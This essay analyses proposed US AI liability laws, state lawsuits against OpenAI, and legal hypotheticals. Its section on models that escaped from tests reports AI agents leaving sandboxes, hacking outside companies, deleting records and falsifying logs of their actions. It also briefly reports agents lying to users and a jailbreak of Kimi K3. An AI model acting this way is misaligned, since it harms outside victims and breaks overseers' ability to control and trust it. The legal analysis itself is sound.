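State attorneys general also brought cases in 2026. On June 1 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. In the strict liability claim, Florida asks the court to treat ChatGPT as a defective product, so a ruling on it would clarify current law much more than another settlement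 would.

Eight more states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accused the company of hurting children and misleading adults about ChatGPT's safety. Tech Times explains that these laws appeal to states because a state can often seek a penalty for each violation, which adds up quickly for a product with millions of users, and often doesn't have to prove that any particular person suffered damage. Companies also find it hard to move these cases into federal court.

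These eight lawsuits are little help in deciding whether AI is a product, because the states' claims don't depend on the answer. A judge in Iowa could find that OpenAI deceived people about ChatGPT without deciding that question. The suits do show that states already have a strong legal tool against AI companies and don't have to wait for Congress. The tool is less useful to families, because civil penalties normally go to the state, and because a company that described its chatbot's dangers honestly would be harder to accuse of deception, even if it could easily have built a safer chatbot.

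The attorneys general also went much further than the AI LEAD Act's endorsers on catastrophic risk. Idaho accuses OpenAI in its complaint of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states cited AI agents that had hacked into other companies and lied to their users. Some of them want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Uthmeier had already asked a Florida court in September for an emergency order against OpenAI, citing AI systems that had hacked outside servers and government websites (Sutton, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).

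OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It is also reviewing what it calls "misaligned models", and said it had found nothing comparable to a July incident in which one of its agents hacked another AI company.

### The case against the bill

The large AI companies appear to have taken no public position on the AI LEAD Act. Most of the published criticism came from libertarians and from lawyers who defend companies against product liability claims.

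Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* objects that the bill would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" instead of keeping America ahead in AI. The article's most alarming details, such as fines of $1 million a day, come from a second Hawley bill it discusses, which would require federal testing and approval. Still, liability can discourage useful products. Suppose a chatbot for people with depression helps 10,000 users a year and seriously harms two. The company might have to pay for all of the harm, but it earns only a subscription fee from each person it helps, however much that help was worth. It might therefore withdraw the chatbot, even though it does far more good than harm.

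Senator Josh Hawley's office replies in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) that the bill holds companies accountable "without stifling innovation", but gives no evidence. A better reply is that a negligence rule wouldn't make the chatbot's maker liable if it had taken every reasonable precaution. That reply is weaker for strict liability claims under the bill, which might make careful developers liable too.

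Startups may suffer most, because a company with five employees might have to settle a weak lawsuit that a large company could afford to fight. In his 2025 blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman raised a more extreme possibility about cases like Garcia's, that plaintiffs' lawyers "will overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he also thought such lawsuits might fail in the end. The industry has grown enormously since then, so extinction looks unlikely, but Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that the threat to a single company can be real.

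Defense lawyers have a more technical complaint about the word "defect". Jamie Lanphear, in the Drug and Device Law Blog's critique, asks what would count as a defect in software. UIC Law Library describes a debate over whether to judge AI by its average performance, its inherent risk or how much control the user has. For example, a self-driving system might crash half as often as human drivers but one day hit a parked fire engine that any human would have seen. A jury may see an obvious defect in that crash even though the system's average performance is excellent.

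Supporters can answer that judges have always had to work out what makes a complicated product defective, and that a detailed definition written in 2025 would already be out of date. That is a good argument for a general standard, but it doesn't justify the bill's ambiguity about whether strict liability requires proof of a safer design.

The bill's breadth is harder to defend. It covers spreadsheets as well as frontier models, and reputational harm as well as physical injury. Lanphear questions how courts would define reputational injury for AI products. The Center for Humane Technology itself takes a narrower position, that "high-risk AI systems" should count as products. If Congress limited the bill to those systems, the bill would still include nearly everything the parents had asked for.

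Lanphear also objects to the bill's findings, which treat it as established that teenagers died after chatbots exploited them, although no court had found a company liable. Legislators don't have to wait for a verdict, and waiting would have achieved little in Garcia's case, which never reached one. But the objection is stronger against the bill's retroactive reach. If the act applied to old injuries, Congress would be describing the facts of pending lawsuits while changing the law that decides them. Supporters could reply that companies already owed a duty of care when they released these products, as Conway's ruling suggests, though that doesn't cover the bill's new kinds of harm.

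Another criticism is that the bill is unnecessary. Dean Ball thinks existing tort law can handle AI, and Garcia's case seems to support him, since she got past the motion to dismiss without a new statute. Supporters of the bill can cite the same case, because she needed seven months and a 49-page ruling to reach the point where a federal statute would have let her start, and a family suing in another state might have to win the same argument again.

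The bill would do much less about free speech. Character.AI had argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what its characters write. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. She said the companies hadn't explained why words strung together by a model should count as speech. FIRE, a free speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also criticized the ruling in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025).

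Reason had hoped that Garcia's case would help decide whether AI companies have a duty of care, but a settlement ended the case first. Congress can't remove constitutional protection from a chatbot's output by declaring the chatbot a product. If an appeals court rules that this output is speech, developers can use that ruling against claims under the AI LEAD Act too. Claims about missing age checks would probably survive, but claims about the messages themselves would be much more likely to fail.

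## Proposals for stricter liability for catastrophic harm

Most published criticism of the AI LEAD Act came from people who thought it would make developers pay too often. The Future of Life Institute worries instead that, under product liability, victims of a disaster would lose in court because they couldn't prove what was wrong with the model.

Suppose a man uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it in a subway, killing 150 people. He has no money, so their families sue the developer. They need to show how the company trained the model to refuse such requests, what its own tests found, and what better safeguard it could have used. The company holds nearly all of that evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes these development choices as "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". A judge can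 order the company to hand over its documents, but that doesn't help if the company never recorded what the families need to prove. Even with complete records, experts may be unable to explain why the model answered.

The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer that a product was defective if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. That inference depends on experience with similar incidents, which courts have for exploding bottles but nobody has for nerve agents made with the help of AI.

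In July 2026 the institute published two model bills for state legislatures. The strict liability bill removes the need to prove a defect, but only after the largest disasters. The product liability bill keeps that requirement but is meant to make a defect easier to prove.

### Strict liability for the largest disasters

The strict liability bill treats frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting or storing explosives. The institute had already recommended this approach in *Vision into Action*, its response to a Senate plan for AI policy. A developer would owe damages for all the catastrophic harm its model caused, no matter how careful the developer had been. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

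This would make the subway families' case much simpler. They would have to prove that the model was a cause of the attack, but not that it was defective. The company couldn't defend itself by showing that its filters were the best in the industry or that the model had behaved unexpectedly.

The institute also expects strict liability to make companies improve their models before release. Strict liability has the greatest advantage over negligence when only the company knows about a precaution. Suppose a developer's researchers find a safer training method that costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The method prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth using. Under a negligence rule, the company might avoid liability for skipping it, because the victims' experts wouldn't know it existed. Under strict liability, the company would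 owe the $20 billion if the disaster happened, whatever the experts knew, so the method would save it $10 million in expected damages. This calculation assumes that the company could pay $20 billion.

The bill does nearly the opposite of Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected careless developers from liability for the largest disasters. The institute's approach makes more sense, but any fixed threshold produces odd results. If the nerve agent killed 95 people and seriously injured 400, the victims' families would again have to prove negligence or a defect, and the same evidence would be missing.

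The bill also adds up harm over any 12-month period, so it could cover cases that don't look like catastrophes. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users caused 100 suicides in a year, its developer might be strictly liable for all of them, even though each death happened separately. The developer would probably dispute whether the chatbot caused each death.

Causation could be difficult to prove in the subway case too. The attacker might have used three companies' chatbots and many chemistry papers. The bill makes all the frontier developers that helped build a model jointly and severally liable, but that doesn't settle which of three unrelated models contributed to the harm.

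A special rule would apply to developers that release a model's weights and so lose the ability to monitor or withdraw it. For five years after release, they would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions modified by others. Suppose a company released its weights in March 2027, and a terrorist removed the safeguards and used the model in an attack in February 2032. The company would be liable, because anyone who releases weights can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards. If the attack came in April 2032, the victims' families would have to rely on negligence or another existing claim.

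Many technology companies would dislike this rule. More than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). They argue that these models strengthen defenses and make AI more transparent. The rule wouldn't ban open-weight models, but five years of exposure to unlimited damages might lead a cautious company to stop releasing weights. The same report describes how Mindgard, a British security company, got the Chinese model Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. That supports holding somebody responsible, but a state court would struggle to collect damages from a developer in China.

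### Making a defect easier to prove

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier models as products under state law and their developers as the manufacturers. Victims would still have to prove a defect under the state's ordinary rules, including a reasonable alternative design where the state requires one. The bill mainly adds a list of evidence that courts must consider.

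Human control is at the top of the list. The court would have to consider whether a person could have intervened in time, given the speed of the system and how easily anyone could reverse its actions. A control that is impractical to use wouldn't protect the developer. For example, an AI agent that manages a regional power grid might cut off three cities in four seconds, when an operator needs two minutes to log in and use the developer's stop button.

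The court would also examine the developer's safety and security measures, including protection against theft of the weights and safeguards that stand up reasonably well to jailbreaking (the use of prompts to get around a model's restrictions). It would look at testing before release too, including whether the testers had enough independence, time and access to find serious problems. A developer couldn't win simply by showing that it had followed the state of the art, which is sensible because the whole industry might be testing too little.

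Developers would have to keep records of all this, including test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behavior, for at least six years after release. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. For example, if the company that made the grid agent had no record of testing the stop button, the court could conclude that the button was inadequate.

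This addresses the problem of hidden evidence, but it has limits. The inference is optional for the court and applies only to the factors that bear on a defect. If the developer in the subway case had lost the logs of the attacker's conversations, the bill wouldn't let the court assume that the attacker had used its model, so the families would have to rely on the general rules about lost evidence.

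The institute's bills differ from the AI LEAD Act on most of the main points:

| | AI LEAD Act | Strict liability bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Nearly all software that helps make predictions or decisions | General-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and can cause catastrophic harm | General-purpose models that could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major infrastructure disruption |
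| Minimum harm | None; emotional distress and reputational injury count | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant infrastructure disruption | None |
| What the victim must prove | Careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise or a dangerous defect, plus causation | Catastrophic harm and causation | A defect under state law, plus causation |
| Who pays | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Frontier developers only | Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause |
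| Who may sue | Victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General | Victims, including in class actions, and the attorney general | Anyone who can sue under the state's product liability law |
| Time limit | Four years from discovery | Six years from discovery | The state's existing limit |

Both of the institute's bills cover more than rogue superintelligence. Under the product liability bill, the family of the boy with the AI girlfriend could probably sue if the app ran on a general-purpose model, because severe psychological harm is one of the dangers that bring a model under the bill. But the bill would give them less to base a claim on than the AI LEAD Act, which offers four routes to damages and clearly lists the harms that can be compensated.

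The bills treat deployers differently. Suppose a hospital buys an AI scheduling agent that runs on a large company's model, and the agent shuts down the region's ambulance dispatch. The hospital would owe nothing under the strict liability bill. Under the product liability bill, it could be jointly liable with the model's developer if its own conduct, such as turning off the monitoring, was a proximate cause. Under the AI LEAD Act, it would be liable if it had substantially modified or intentionally misused the agent, or if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the courts' reach.

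Both of the institute's bills would also cancel contracts that make a smaller company reimburse a frontier developer for damages. The institute says developers use such contracts to shift liability to startups, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The AI LEAD Act also limits unfair contract terms but doesn't mention reimbursement.

The product liability bill would take effect 90 days after enactment and apply only to harm that occurs after that, even if the model is older. Its treatment of past harm is fairer than that of the AI LEAD Act, which would cover injuries that occurred before enactment.

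### Models below the compute threshold

The strict liability bill has a serious gap because it covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If one of those models helped the subway attacker, the bill wouldn't apply. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If that continues, developers will need less and less computing power to build equally dangerous models.

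The threshold also brings back the problem of hidden evidence. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power behind Claude have typically been too high. Victims could sue over a model that outsiders believed was above the threshold, then learn from the company's records a year later that it wasn't.

The product liability bill mostly avoids this. It puts the figure of 10^26 in brackets so that each state can choose its own, and it also covers any company that controls a model with the listed dangerous capabilities. The institute's *Vision into Action* had recommended several thresholds, any one of which would bring a system under scrutiny. The strict liability bill covers only models that meet both the computing and capability tests.

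The simplest fix would be to delete the computing test. Courts would then have to decide what a model is capable of, which could be hard in the abstract but much easier after the model had caused a catastrophe. A state that wanted a clear numerical threshold could use research spending, as Dean Ball's draft does for safety frameworks, because more efficient training doesn't necessarily lower a company's total budget.

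### The September hearing and the hacking bill

Congress took up liability again in autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked government websites and other businesses. On September 30, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on such attacks. He argued that a company should be responsible if it recklessly builds an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, Roll Call reported.

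The next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉, people or companies that operate an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause damage through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

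For developers, that standard is close to negligence. Hawley had described the plan as liability for reckless design, and recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. The difference matters because Murphy wants executives to face possible prison time, and American criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. Developers would also find it hard to claim they didn't know their agents could hack, because the large companies test for that ability.

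The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases under the bill. Hacking victims can sue under the existing act if they meet certain conditions, but the act bars lawsuits over negligently designed software. Unless the final bill removed that bar, a business whose servers an agent had damaged might have to wait for an attorney general to act.

The idea had support from both parties. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that several senators at the hearing wanted civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. But most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating to avoid falling behind.

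The Trump administration also prefers liability to new safety rules, but it thinks existing law is enough. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, attributes this view to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that "it remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

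### Paul Ohm's testimony

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws could fail against AI agents because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a requirement written for human offenders. An agent might break into a hospital's network while trying to finish an unrelated task, even though no one intended it to. Ohm thought state tort law could help because judges can adapt old principles to new situations.

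LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested Congress let consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack. Ohm also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury.

Ohm's proposal would help many people whom the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would leave out. If an AI agent disabled a single patient's ventilator, the family could recover damages without proving carelessness, regardless of how much computing power had gone into the model. But the proposal wouldn't help the subway families, because a nerve agent attack isn't a cyber incident. It also wouldn't help a city that lost $5 billion in a blackout that hurt nobody.

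The technical witnesses mostly asked for measures that would take effect before an accident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wanted independent evaluators to have the same access as a company's employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group had tentatively endorsed the RISE Act, wanted companies to disclose incident logs and the amount of computing power they devote to alignment research. These measures could also help victims in court by creating evidence that the developer doesn't control.

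### Two House drafts

On October 7, a week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and is meant to clarify who is liable when agents cause harm.

A third party could be a hospital whose records an agent deletes while working for someone else. The hospital never accepted the developer's terms, so it isn't bound by an arbitration clause. Under current law, however, it would have to persuade a court that the developer owed it a duty of care, and it might recover nothing if it had lost only revenue. Trahan's draft targets these kinds of obstacles. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes the draft as a way to make suing for damages easier. That is a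 more modest goal than strict liability, because claimants may still have to prove that the developer was careless.

The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer. It seems to follow the plan that Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

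Liability for unintended actions would suit the recent hacking cases, because the companies had never told their agents to attack anyone. How strict it would be depends on whether a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have to pay. The subway attack is a harder case because the model did what its user intended. The developer would be liable only if the law considered the developer's intentions and not the user's.

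Like the AI LEAD Act, the SAFE AI Act would rely on the threat of lawsuits, but it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### The case against strict liability

The comparison with explosives is weaker than it looks, because a demolition company that sets off dynamite is strictly liable for the damage, but the factory that sold it usually isn't. American courts have also generally refused to treat selling guns as an abnormally dangerous activity, even when a criminal later uses one. A developer whose model helps a terrorist resembles the factory or the gun shop. The developer is more like the demolition company if its model escapes from a test and shuts down a power grid, since no outsider chose to cause the harm.

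Supporters of strict liability can reasonably reply that an AI company running a model on its own servers can monitor requests and refuse to answer, whereas a dynamite factory can't watch what its customers do. This reply doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer has given up that control. For those models, supporters have to argue that the developer should be liable because it chose to give up control.

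The institute's bill also classifies frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". In tort cases, courts normally judge whether an activity is unusually dangerous by the risk it posed before anything went wrong, since almost any activity looks dangerous after it has killed 100 people. The bill's wording therefore makes little sense as a description of AI development, but its practical effect is more defensible because it leaves everyday accidents under ordinary law.

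A more important objection is that liability can keep useful products off the market, as in the example of the chatbot for people with depression. Suppose a new model could find thousands of security flaws in hospital software, but has a small chance of helping someone cause a major blackout. The company may have to pay for the blackout if it releases the model, but if it keeps the model private, it owes nothing to hospitals that criminals hack through flaws the model would have found.

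Exempting deployers from strict liability also weakens their incentive to take precautions. A bank could give an agent its administrator passwords, turn off every alarm to save money, and leave the developer strictly liable for the resulting disaster. The bank's victims could still sue it for negligence, because the institute's bill preserves existing claims, but they would have little reason to if they could collect everything from the developer more easily. Ohm's plan is better on this point because it makes deployers strictly liable as well.

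Strict liability could also make companies less open about accidents. On October 9, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Eastland reports. Under strict liability, the main question left for a trial is whether the model caused the harm. An honest incident report could therefore decide a billion-dollar case, which would give a company's lawyers good reason to keep such reports vague.

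The record-keeping rule in the institute's product liability bill would partly counter that temptation, so a state would do better to pass both bills than the strict liability bill alone. In its *AI Liability Report* (2025), which dealt with AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation called for more research on combining approaches to liability. For catastrophes, the most useful combination might be strict liability, a duty to keep logs of who used the model and what it did, and an adverse inference about causation if those logs are missing.

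## Whether either bill would reach a catastrophe

Neither Senate bill has a separate rule for disasters, unlike the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill. A judge would have to apply the same words to 2,000 deaths as to one boy's injuries. No court has interpreted either bill, so any conclusion about their effect rests on a reading of the text that a judge could reject.

Three cases show where the bills' wording matters most. The first happened in 2026, when AI models broke out of tests, though without catastrophic harm. The other two are hypothetical. In one, a criminal makes a pathogen with a released model. In the other, a dam fails because a licensed engineer relied on an AI system's error.

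### Models that escaped from tests

Two OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, an isolated computer environment for testing, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face reported the break-in to US law enforcement in July 2026 and blamed an attacker using an AI agent, but no human had taken part, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped their controls and 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the agents falsified the records of what they had done.

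Anthropic then searched its own test records. On July 30, it disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it later found a fourth. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names Irregular as the outside company that ran the tests with Anthropic. Each model had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

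In September Anthropic described the damage in more detail. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

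Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed something similar, under the headline "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI". The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during the institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

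None of the companies reported any deaths, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said he doesn't plan to sue. But suppose a model under test had got into a hospital chain's network and deleted its medication records, and 110 patients had died from wrong doses before the staff noticed. Could their families sue under the AI LEAD Act?

The developer would argue that the bill covers only products already supplied to someone else. Strict liability requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and the alternative design test uses the same point in time. The warning test depends on what the developer knew when the product left its control. Arguably, a model still in testing has not been sold or distributed and has not left the developer's control.

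Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that ordinary product liability law generally doesn't reach harm from a model that is used only inside the company, stolen, or given to a trusted tester, because the product hasn't been sold or commercially distributed. He considers this a serious gap, since many people in the industry expect internal use to cause some of the worst harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly notes that a model can escape or be stolen before any customer has used it.

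The families could argue that the bill covers AI systems a company has not sold. The U.S. Senate text defines a developer to include a company that builds an AI system for its "own personal or commercial use", which would add very little if the bill applied only to products the company had sold. The definition of design includes testing and auditing, and the basic claim for careless design mentions only a failure to take reasonable care and the resulting harm, not a sale. On this reading, the careless design was the test itself, and the reasonable alternative was a test environment with no internet connection. Anthropic has said it believes the four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, which strongly supports the families' case that a reasonable alternative existed.

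The bill applies the alternative design test to claims of careless design, and that test requires proof about "the time of sale or distribution". To rule for the families, a judge would therefore have to treat the model's first use as a distribution or hold that the test doesn't apply to models nobody has distributed. The developer could also argue that the phrase "own personal or commercial use" covers a company that both sells a model and uses it. The families would have a respectable argument for negligence, but they would probably lose on strict liability, because that claim itself requires a sale or distribution.

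The OpenAI incident shows how arbitrary the line could be. One of the two models was internal, and OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had distributed Sol by the time of the break-in. OpenAI could answer that the copies in the test were a different product because they ran with weaker safeguards than the public version. A court might accept the claim over Sol and reject the one over the internal model, although both models took part in the same attack.

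A similar question is whether giving Irregular access to a model for Anthropic's tests counts as distribution. Ramakrishnan would say no under ordinary law, because a private test isn't commercial. The AI LEAD Act uses the word "distribution" without "commercial", so the families could argue that it covers more than commercial distribution. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding "or use" after "sale or distribution".

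The RISE Act would not affect the hospital case, because no licensed professional was using the model to serve a client. State tort law would still apply. As Hyperdimensional puts it, tort liability "always exists in the background" unless a law removes it. A negligence claim doesn't require a sale, so the families could sue a developer for running a dangerous test carelessly, even if Congress passed neither bill. California has also barred defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI acted autonomously.

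A state-law claim for strict liability would be harder. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that if courts consider AI socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. UK Human Rights Blog compares the escapes with *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay although he had not been careless. A sandbox, like a reservoir, is meant to keep something in, but English courts now confine the rule to isolated escapes from land.

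### A criminal makes a pathogen

Suppose a man with some laboratory training gets several weeks of help from a released chatbot, makes a virus and spreads it in an airport. Two thousand people die, including him. He leaves no money, so the families sue the developer.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI has given a good reason to hold the developer liable. Arnold argues that liability doesn't deter people who know they are breaking the law, while developers and some deployers have the most control over whether powerful AI reaches those people. The RISE Act wouldn't protect the developer in this case, even if the man were a licensed doctor, because he wasn't treating a patient.

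The AI LEAD Act applies to a released model, so the families would avoid the argument about distribution. They would also have little trouble showing that the misuse was foreseeable. In 2023, several leading companies promised the White House that they would test whether their models could make weapons easier to develop. A company that has tested for this danger can hardly call it unforeseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues think that public warnings by experts are further evidence that it was foreseeable.

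Proximate cause is more difficult. The bill requires it for every route to damages but doesn't define it, so federal judges would probably borrow from existing tort law. The developer would argue that the murderer's decision broke the causal chain between its conduct and the deaths. Courts once accepted that argument more readily, but the modern trend is to accept it only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen the third party's crime.

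Ramakrishnan cites an American Law Institute guideline that fits the families' case well. Under it, if the chance of a crime is what makes someone's conduct careless, the crime doesn't excuse them. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's keys on the counter isn't excused because a burglar used them. He also cites a 2008 Florida Supreme Court decision that an organization that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

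The anthrax case isn't a perfect match, because the thief took something the laboratory was trying to keep, while the AI company offered its model to the public. The company would rather be compared to car dealers, who generally have no duty to check whether a buyer has a license, or to gun makers, whom some courts have shielded from liability for foreseeable shootings. As with the dynamite factory, these comparisons are weaker for a developer that could have refused the man's requests.

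A judge might also be reluctant to make one company pay for 2,000 deaths. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit liability because it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". Nothing in the AI LEAD Act prevents a federal judge from doing the same by finding no proximate cause. If the sponsors want the bill to cover mass deaths, a sentence on this point would be the most helpful addition.

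The families must also prove that the chatbot made a difference. The man might have gotten the same information from journals or another company's model. Even if his chat logs show that he depended on this chatbot, the families have to connect the deaths to the developer's carelessness, not just to the model. If the company skipped a month of safety tests, for example, the families would have to show that the tests would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have added a safeguard or delayed the release.

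Weil regards this as a major weakness of negligence law for AI. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, because courts often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 case about an overdose of a prescription drug, a federal appeals court reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the conduct caused it. In an older case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the shipowner had to pay full damages.

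Those decisions would help the families if the company had skipped obvious tests, but less so if it had tested carefully and made a debatable judgment about the results. Whether the man could have succeeded without any chatbot would also remain in question, and the answer may depend on expert evidence about his skill.

The bill counts anyone who uses an AI system as a deployer, including the murderer. A deployer who intentionally misuses the system is liable as a developer if the misuse is "the proximate cause" of the harm, while the developer's own liability requires only "a proximate cause". The company could argue that if the murderer's crime was the proximate cause, its own carelessness can't also have been a proximate cause. That argument probably fails, because the bill elsewhere provides for cases in which developer and deployer both contributed to the harm.

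That other provision creates a worse problem for the families because it makes each wrongdoer liable for the "portion of harm" that its conduct caused. If the deaths justified $10 billion in damages and the jury assigned 90% of the blame to the murderer, the company could claim that it owed only $1 billion. The families would reply that the same provision describes liability as joint and several, so they can collect everything from the company. They could lose $9 billion because of the same ambiguity that might reduce the damages for the boy with the AI girlfriend.

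The families could meet the alternative design test if the safeguards were poor. They could propose a better filter on questions about dangerous viruses or more training to refuse such questions. They could also propose removing certain papers from the training data, because the bill treats the choice of data as part of the design. They would have to show that one of these was feasible when the company released the model. If a competitor already had such a filter, that would be strong evidence.

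If the developer had released the model's weights and the man had trained the safeguards away, the developer might argue that he had made a "substantial modification." But the bill's definition excludes changes that the developer should reasonably have anticipated, and anyone who releases weights should anticipate this one.

The test fits badly when nothing was wrong with the model. Suppose the company's software flagged the man's conversations and an employee closed the alert without reading it. The company was careless in monitoring the customer, and a different model wouldn't have fixed that. The bill's definition of design doesn't mention monitoring how people use a product after release. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about a company that gives a useful but dangerous model to someone plainly unfit to have it. He therefore prefers ordinary negligence, which lets a jury consider the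 company's conduct as a whole.

The families could make that negligence claim under state law because the AI LEAD Act leaves most state law in place. Their lawyers would be wise to bring both claims. The federal claim would rest on a statute that clearly defines AI as a product and lists what counts as its design. The state claim would cover the employee who ignored the alert, though states may differ on whether an AI company owes strangers a duty to prevent such crimes.

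### A dam fails because of an AI error

Suppose a power company hires a licensed engineer to design a dam. She asks an AI tool how much water the spillway must carry in the worst flood, and the tool's answer is far too low. She checks some of the figures, finds them plausible and signs the drawings. Four years after construction, water pours over the top in a heavy storm and the dam collapses, killing 120 people in the town below, none of whom had hired the engineer.

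If the developer had met the conditions for immunity, the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would probably bar their families' claims against it, as it would the claim of the driver on the collapsed bridge. The clause on state law is especially broad because it applies to "any claim" over an error that arises from a professional's use of the product, without specifying who is suing.

The broad reading seems better, even if Senator Lummis never intended it, because "any claim" is fairly clear and findings rarely override a statute's operative words. The families could still argue for a narrower reading. The bill defines a client as someone who relies on the professional's expertise, and its findings concern professionals who choose tools for their clients, which suggests that Congress was thinking about a doctor and a patient rather than a town downstream. Courts also hesitate to take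 away people's right to sue unless a statute clearly requires it.

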